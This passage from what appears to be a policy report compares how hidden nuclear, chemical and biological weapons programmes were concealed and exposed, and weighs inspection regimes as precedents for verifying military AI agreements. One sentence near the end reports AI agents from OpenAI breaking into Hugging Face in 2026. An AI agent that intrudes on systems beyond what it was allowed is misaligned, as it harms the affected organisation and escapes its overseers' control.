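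Civilian cover therefore made Iran's programme slower to detect and much easier to deny, but secrecy may have lowered the quality of the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that the programme's process for making uranium salts was flawed and of low quality compared with what Iran already had in its declared civilian programme. Despite Iran's denials, the UN Security Council passed six resolutions against it between 2006 and 2010, and sanctions damaged its economy. Most of this pressure was aimed at Iran's open uranium enrichment, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to the hidden work.

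### Iran in 2026

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can no longer verify the nuclear material it used to count in Iran. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the day after the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the United States soon joined the attacks. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. In September 2026 the board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action by the Council.

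Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally verify such material every month. By November 2026 they had been unable to do so for about 17 months. The agency also did not know exactly where an enrichment plant at Isfahan was. Iran had announced the plant just before the strikes, and no inspector had visited it.

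Iran says it can't discuss inspections while President Trump threatens further attacks. It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports a statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which pointed out that the head of the IAEA says no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station.

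### Whether the protocol made detection more likely

South Korea is the best evidence that the Additional Protocol works. The government twice refused to let inspectors into the laser centre. It had to let them in once the protocol was in force, and it disclosed the enrichment five months later. The protocol also led Iran to declare a uranium mine at Gchine in 2004. In 2020, inspectors used it to reach two of the undeclared sites in Iran, where they found traces of uranium.

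Other methods deserve some of the credit. The agency detected South Korea's plutonium years before the protocol applied there, by taking samples at a site it already inspected. Intelligence also helped inspectors find Iran's undeclared sites, after Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018. The protocol gave inspectors a right to visit, but they needed other information to know where to go.

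The Additional Protocol is voluntary. The IAEA (2025) records that Iran applied it from December 2003 to February 2006 and from January 2016 to February 2021. Syria never adopted it. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the agency had not known about and later concluded was very likely an undeclared reactor. States that expect to cheat have a reason to stay out of the protocol, so a clean record among the more than 140 states that have it in force does not prove that it deters anyone.

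The cases suggest that the protocol raises the chance of detection considerably at known research centres, but much less at secret sites.

### The programmes nobody found

The known cases give a rough idea of how long hidden nuclear work stays hidden.

| Undeclared activity | Started | First strong evidence | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's calutrons | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 |
| South Korea's chemical enrichment | 1979 | 2004 | 25 |
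| South Korea's plutonium | 1982 | 1997 | 15 |
| South Korea's laser enrichment | 2000 | 2004 | 4 |
| Iran's weapons research | About 1989 | 2002 | 13 |

India is left out because its plants were never secret. Across the other activities, there were five discoveries in a combined 66 years of concealment, or about 8 per cent a year. This happens to match the yearly chance of detection assumed for civilian cover in the payoff model, but the true figure could be very different.

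The main problem with the table is that it can include only activities that somebody found, so it probably makes detection look more likely than it was. Suppose 20 governments ran hidden programmes, ten carelessly and ten carefully, and outsiders found nine of the careless programmes and two of the careful ones. Historians would know of 11 programmes, mostly careless ones, and might conclude that governments are bad at keeping nuclear secrets. Recent programmes are also likely to be missing. If a state started one in 2015 and it took as long to surface as South Korea's chemical enrichment did, outsiders would not learn of it until 2040.

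The record also leaves out governments that were deterred from starting a hidden programme because they thought the risk was too great. They would have left little evidence, perhaps only a memorandum in a closed archive. Much of the concealment in the table also dates from before inspectors took wipe samples, so the same work might be discovered sooner today.

South Africa shows how a finished programme could have stayed out of the record. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed only in 1993 that it had built them. Other governments had suspected a weapons programme since at least 1977, when satellites spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, but they did not know that it had produced bombs. Inspectors could later check much of South Africa's account because enriching uranium had left material to measure and operating records to compare. A programme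 that stopped at computer models and detonator tests would have left them much less to check, so such programmes are probably the most under-represented in the record.

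## Chemical and biological programmes hidden in industry, and how AI compares

Inspectors who suspect a nuclear programme can look for uranium. Chemical and biological weapons programmes leave less to look for, because they can use much the same factories and staff as makers of pesticides, medicines and vaccines. This makes them closer to military AI, which also takes most of what it needs from civilian work. Inspectors visit private companies under the chemical weapons treaty, but the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors.

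### Iraq's pesticide company

Iraq's army opened a small chemical weapons laboratory in 1971, but large-scale production began only in 1981, when Iraq faced defeat in its war with Iran. The UN Security Council's *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) explains that the programme needed cover because Iraq could not yet make the equipment or ingredients and had to persuade foreign companies to sell them. Iraq therefore named the programme the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. The cover was plausible because pesticide plants used similar equipment and Iraq's farms needed pesticides. According to UNMOVIC, the UN body that inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003, the state organisation overseeing the establishment was also responsible for artillery and air defence.

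The cover satisfied suppliers, but Iraq exposed the programme by using the weapons. Iran Chamber Society's *Chemical Warfare In The Iran-Iraq War 1980-1988* reports that the US government concluded in March 1984 that Iraq had used lethal chemical weapons. Two days later the Red Cross announced that 160 wounded fighters in Tehran hospitals had symptoms pointing to banned substances. UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons the same month, about three years after large-scale production began.

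Iraq's programme continued after it was exposed. Iraq later declared that it had made about 3,850 tons of chemical agents by 1991, mostly after 1984, and had used more than 101,000 chemical munitions in its war with Iran. No treaty then banned making chemical weapons, though a 1925 agreement banned using them. The Security Council only condemned the attacks, partly because several powerful governments did not want Iran to win. In the payoff model, Iraq's loss from getting caught was close to zero.

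Exporting countries began coordinating their controls in 1985, and Iraq planned to make its own ingredients. A US intelligence assessment from August 1990, published in The Black Vault's *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program*, predicted that Iraq would be making nearly all of them by 1993. It also estimated that Iraq was producing 2,000 tons a year at the end of the war, which is more than half of what Iraq later declared for the whole decade. Either the analysts overestimated or Iraq declared too little.

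The real penalty came in 1991, after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The ceasefire terms let UN inspectors go anywhere at any time but also required them to respect Iraq's sovereignty, and UNMOVIC notes that this ambiguity left the mandate open to challenge. By 1994 inspectors had overseen the destruction of about 22,000 filled munitions. Iraq still claimed to have done only laboratory research on its most advanced nerve agent, until evidence that inspectors uncovered by 1995 led it to admit making 3.9 tons. Two years later, inspectors identified another 325 pieces of production equipment that Iraq had kept.

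The inspectors succeeded by combining purchase records, documents, interviews, defectors' accounts, suppliers' information and samples. The UN Security Council's overview stresses documents, because the physical evidence may no longer exist. Documents would matter even more for a small AI programme, which might leave nothing except records.

Iraq's civilian industry later caused a false alarm. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reports that UN inspectors had tagged and monitored dual-use chemical equipment throughout Iraq. The inspectors left in 1998, while the chemical industry was recovering. In October 2002 a CIA assessment, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, stated that Iraq had begun making chemical weapons again, but production had ended in 1991. Iraq had used real factories to hide weapons before, so analysts had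 some reason to be suspicious when the factories reopened.

### Libya's medicine factory

Libya hired the West German company Imhausen-Chemie in 1984, through a middleman in London, to help build a chemical complex called Pharma 150 at Rabta, in the desert south of Tripoli. Libya said the plant would make medicines. According to *Libya Chemical Facilities*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons threats, Siemens thought its control system was for a factory in Hong Kong, and a Japanese company thought its machine tools were for a desalination plant. Each supplier saw only a small part of the project, like the online workers who labelled drone images for Google without knowing the work was for the Pentagon.

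West German intelligence had received reports of Libyan interest in chemical weapons since 1980, and American satellites spotted the construction at Rabta. The Reagan administration made the plant's purpose public in the autumn of 1988, about four years after the contract. The evidence was still open to dispute, since many of the suspicious features were apparently normal for a pharmaceutical plant, according to a paper in GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive. Rabta also had surface-to-air missiles, which are presumably not normal for such a plant.

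Libya had not signed a ban on making chemical weapons, so it broke no agreement by making them. The courts punished its suppliers. The head of Imhausen was sentenced to five years in 1990 for tax and export offences. He admitted selling Libya a chemical plant but did not admit that it was for weapons. The United States also threatened to bomb Rabta. In March 1990 Libya announced that a fire had destroyed the plant, but satellite photographs showed very little damage, and Western governments suspected a hoax. Gaddafi later opened a real medicine factory there. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Chemical Milestones*, the CIA judged in 1995 that Rabta was inactive but could still make chemical weapons.

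Exposure slowed Libya's programme, but it also led the country to begin a new plant inside a mountain at Tarhuna. Libya described the plant at various times as a petrochemical complex and as part of a national water project. Western governments disrupted its purchases, and the work stalled.

NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* reports that after Libya renounced its chemical weapons in 2003, inspectors confirmed only 23 tonnes of mustard gas, although Western sources had claimed that the country could make up to 40 tons a month. A US commission criticised analysts for treating what Libya had bought as proof of what it could make. An analyst who counts a rival's smuggled chips could make the same mistake.

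Iraq produced more than 150 times as much chemical agent as inspectors found in Libya, although both countries hid their programmes in civilian industry and relied on West German suppliers. The main difference was probably political. Western governments put pressure on Libya while its plant was new, whereas Iraq was already fighting a war that many of them did not want it to lose.

### New nerve agents during talks on a ban

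The Soviet Union spent years negotiating a ban on chemical weapons while its chemists developed new ones. The work began in the early 1970s at a state chemistry institute in Moscow and continued after Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1987 that the country had stopped making chemical weapons. The quantities produced were probably tiny compared with the Soviet stockpile of about 40,000 tons, but outsiders have never had a full account.

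Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the institute, was responsible for keeping foreign spies from detecting its work. In September 1992, a few months before Russia signed the ban, he and a colleague exposed the new agents in a Moscow newspaper. Mirzayanov also said that factories could have passed off some of the ingredients as farm chemicals. Russia jailed him and tried him in secret before dropping the case in 1994. The programme had stayed hidden for about 20 years, and exposing it harmed Mirzayanov more than the government.

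Developing the agents in secret was lawful before the treaty took effect, but keeping them afterwards without declaring them was cheating. Other governments did little about it until someone used one of the agents in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, the UK blames Russian operatives for the attack, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. Russia denies responsibility. More than 20 governments expelled Russian diplomats in 2018, but they were responding to the attack, which came 26 years after Mirzayanov's article.

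### Biopreparat

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons. The next year it created Biopreparat, which FAS's *Biopreparat* describes as a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as cover for weapons work. Biopreparat had about forty research and production sites. Roughly half its staff developed new weapons, and the rest worked on cures and antidotes. Other institutes worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences and the health and agriculture ministries. In all, Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 nominally civilian sites and five military ones. By some estimates, the whole programme employed as many as 65,000 people.

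Some scientists joined these programmes without knowing their purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik directed an institute in Leningrad that officially developed vaccines and ways of protecting crops. His obituary in The Guardian (2001) says that he learned the institute's real purpose only after its laboratory was running.

In 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons programme, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

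Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and gave Western governments their first detailed account of Biopreparat, 16 years after its creation. Early in 1991 American and British experts visited four of its sites. Their hosts had prepared civilian explanations, and the visitors left suspicious but without proof. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. According to a 2013 publication by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Alibek called what the Soviet Union had told the world "a lie from beginning to end".

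The Soviet Union faced almost no penalty for breaking the treaty on this scale. Britain and the United States protested mostly in private, because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. The United States later paid many of the scientists to do peaceful research so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Zilinskas, an American specialist, points out that the defectors described only the nominally civilian part of the programme. The defence ministry's part was larger, and outsiders still know little about it.

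The four programmes stayed hidden for a combined total of about 43 years, so outsiders exposed roughly 9 per cent of them a year, close to the 8 per cent in the nuclear cases. Outsiders discovered the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, which depended on foreign suppliers, within about four years, but the Soviet Union supplied itself and kept its two programmes hidden for 16 and about 20 years. The United States would be more like the Soviet Union in supplying itself, and so would China once it could make enough of its own chips.

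### What the chemical treaty's inspectors may see

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reports that the convention has 193 members. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons and the factories that made them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state means to use as a weapon, including ones not yet invented. Inspectors cannot observe intent, so routine checks depend on three lists, which group chemicals by how dangerous they are as weapons and how much civilian industry needs them. Companies that handle more than set amounts of the listed chemicals report to their government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Governments must also declare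 many plants that make large quantities of other organic chemicals.

Inspectors then visit some of these plants to check the declarations and look for signs of banned chemicals. Before the pandemic they made about 240 industry visits a year. With more than 4,000 plants open to inspection, that averages only one visit per plant about every 17 years, although inspectors visit plants handling the riskiest chemicals far more often.

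The lists also fall out of date. Treaty members did not add the new Soviet nerve agents until 2019, more than 25 years after Mirzayanov's article. An AI agreement that banned military targeting models but inspected only training runs above a set size would have a similar gap, and developers would probably find ways round it much faster than chemists did.

The treaty provides for managed access to protect trade secrets. A company can cover a control panel, lock away unrelated papers, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It must then find another way to answer their concerns. Chemical companies helped negotiators design these rules and hosted trial inspections, which is probably one reason they accepted the result.

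This works because inspectors can test a sample for a banned chemical without learning the whole recipe for a product. Separating evidence from secrets is harder with AI. If the crop-survey company hid its image labels as a trade secret, it would also hide the best evidence of what its model was for. Researchers have proposed sealed tests that might eventually separate the two, but chemical inspectors already have equipment that does this.

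Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state can't refuse, although it can manage the inspectors' access. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No state has ever used this procedure, even though it seems ideal for finding weapons programmes hidden in civilian industry.

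A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal some of its intelligence, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. It may also face a demand to inspect its own sites in return. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site. Inspectors can watch the exits during this delay, which makes it hard to remove a production line, but a company could delete an AI model in minutes without them noticing.

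Libya and Syria also hid chemical weapons while they were members, and outsiders got a fuller account only after each government fell. Libya joined in 2004 under Gaddafi, and after he fell in 2011 the new authorities reported two sites he had never declared. Syria joined in 2013, and its new government has cooperated since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports the first destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

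The treaty has still led members to destroy all the stockpiles they declared, and a member hiding a large new one would now have to lie in its formal declarations. Britain wants members to update the inspection system by a review in 2028, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Money may be a more immediate problem. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

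### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectorate or routine inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members also exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but many don't submit one, and nobody checks the reports that others submit.

Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the checks would not catch cheats and would expose company secrets and American biodefence work. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits. Daley adds that governments disagreed over export controls, which several developing countries wanted to loosen. He thinks the technology made these disputes harder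 to settle, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Iraq's experience partly supports the American argument. UNMOVIC describes a biological programme that was much smaller than the chemical one and used sites such as a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant. UN inspectors visited the main production site, Al Hakam, in 1991. Iraq said it made animal feed, and the inspectors could not prove otherwise. But they kept investigating, and in 1995 evidence from foreign suppliers helped force Iraq to admit the programme. Inspection worked in the end, but it took four years and required powers that no state would accept voluntarily.

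Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by an independent observer, reports that Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, while the United States has questioned wording about "legally binding" measures. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, at least informally. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes the Italian ambassador's warning that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

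Even if adopted in full, the draft would not create inspections. It proposes another working group to discuss verification, and in August delegates were still arguing about what the group should cover.

Despite all this, few states seem to have built biological weapons. CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit, but it probably also helped that the weapons are slow and hard to control. The United States gave them up in 1969, before the treaty existed. A ban without inspectors is more likely to work when armies don't much want the weapon.

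### Four kinds of programme compared

The table has two columns for AI because a frontier model and a small targeting tool differ in almost every row.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Frontier AI | Small military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | Large plants, traces of uranium | Factories that resemble civilian ones, chemical residues | Laboratories that resemble civilian ones, few lasting traces | Large data centres and their power supply | Almost none before field trials |
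| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Some ingredients and equipment | Skilled people | Advanced chips, electricity, top researchers | Military data and access to weapons for testing |
| Overlap with civilian work | Large until the last steps | Large | Very large | Nearly complete | Nearly complete until labelling and testing |
| Breakout time | Weeks to months, with the material in hand | Probably weeks to months, with a suitable plant | Probably weeks to months, with a suitable plant and staff | Hours for office tasks, months for weapons | Months, mostly for testing |
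| Amount that matters militarily | Kilograms | Hundreds of tons in a long war | Much less than for chemical weapons | One model and the chips to run it | One file |
| Ease of copying | None, as each bomb needs new material | None, as each ton needs new ingredients | High for people with the skills | Very high for the model, low for the chips | Very high |
| Usual source of exposure | Intelligence, samples, defectors | Suppliers, use in war, insiders | Defectors, accidents | Probably staff and chip records | Staff, published papers and purchase notices so far |

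A frontier data centre is at least as easy to see as an enrichment plant, but seeing it reveals much less about what it is used for. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent is strong evidence of a weapons programme, whereas 100,000 chips could be running almost any workload. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because few factories make them and inspectors could count them. But a chip can return to civilian work an hour after a breach, with no trace of the breach left on it. Small military models do not need many chips, so the scarce inputs are labelled military data and somewhere to test, both of which an army already has.

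AI also overlaps with civilian work more than the other technologies do. Iraq's pesticide company eventually had to fill shells, which has no civilian use. An army can move a general model from office work to targeting without changing it, so the breakout time for frontier AI can be as short as hours. Putting a model into a weapon takes months because of the testing.

The amounts that must be hidden differ even more. Iraq needed thousands of tons of chemical agents for its war, which required factories, lorries and stores that somebody may notice. If an inspector had missed one per cent of Iraq's chemicals, about 38 tons would have stayed hidden, a small fraction of what the army used. But an army that keeps one hidden copy of a targeting model keeps the whole capability, because it can copy the file to every missile brigade it has.

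However, a state that copies a model still needs hardware to run it. A thousand drones need a thousand onboard chips, and thousands of software agents attacking a network need a data centre. The chips in drones are cheap and common, so counting them would reveal little. The computing power that frontier models need could limit how much a state gains from a stolen or hidden copy.

The last row is the least certain, because nobody has yet uncovered a hidden breach of an AI agreement. Google's staff exposed Maven, and Chinese researchers and the PLA published the other evidence. A government that was cheating would stop publishing, so insiders would be the most important source of evidence, as they were in the Soviet Union. Accidents might also provide some, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 and revealed part of what they could do. But a government can explain away even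 a deadly accident, as the Soviet Union did for more than a decade after dozens of people died at Sverdlovsk.

### Whether biotechnology is the closer precedent

Vaynman and Volpe's scores suggest that biotechnology is a better match for AI than nuclear weapons are, because both are widely used in the economy and their military uses are hard to tell apart from civilian work. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often have inspections in mind, since an agency already inspects nuclear sites. For small military models, the table mostly supports the comparison with biotechnology. In both cases, the weapon takes up little space and is easy to copy, its makers look like civilian scientists, and outsiders learn about it mainly from people who leave.

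The argument against the comparison is that frontier computing is concentrated and visible. Daley places it between missile silos and biotechnology in this respect. The chips in a large training cluster are easier to count than anything in biology. Biopreparat could hide a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine institute, but a frontier training run is too large for a university basement. Daley also notes that the same cluster may serve companies, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so the comparison with silos is imperfect too.

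This objection seems right for the training of frontier models, but it doesn't apply after training. A company might train a large model in a declared data centre, under inspection, and then release it or distil it into smaller ones. An army can then adapt a copy on a few chips. Even inspectors who had monitored all of the training might not know which laboratories were turning the model into a weapon.

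AI may be harder to limit than biotechnology, partly because armed forces have more use for it. Many gave up biological weapons because they had little use for them, but they already use AI to sort intelligence and find targets. A ban on military AI therefore can't rely on a lack of military interest, and the gain from cheating is larger.

The chemical treaty may be a more useful model than either. It covers an industry found in almost every country, bans weapons according to their purpose, and concentrates inspections on the plants that matter most. An AI agreement could copy this by banning certain military uses and inspecting only large data centres, but it would miss most small-scale work. The chemical treaty can tolerate small gaps because a few kilograms of a hidden chemical weapon would not decide a war. Small gaps in an AI agreement could be more serious, since a few gigabytes of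 hidden targeting software could be enough to equip a whole army.
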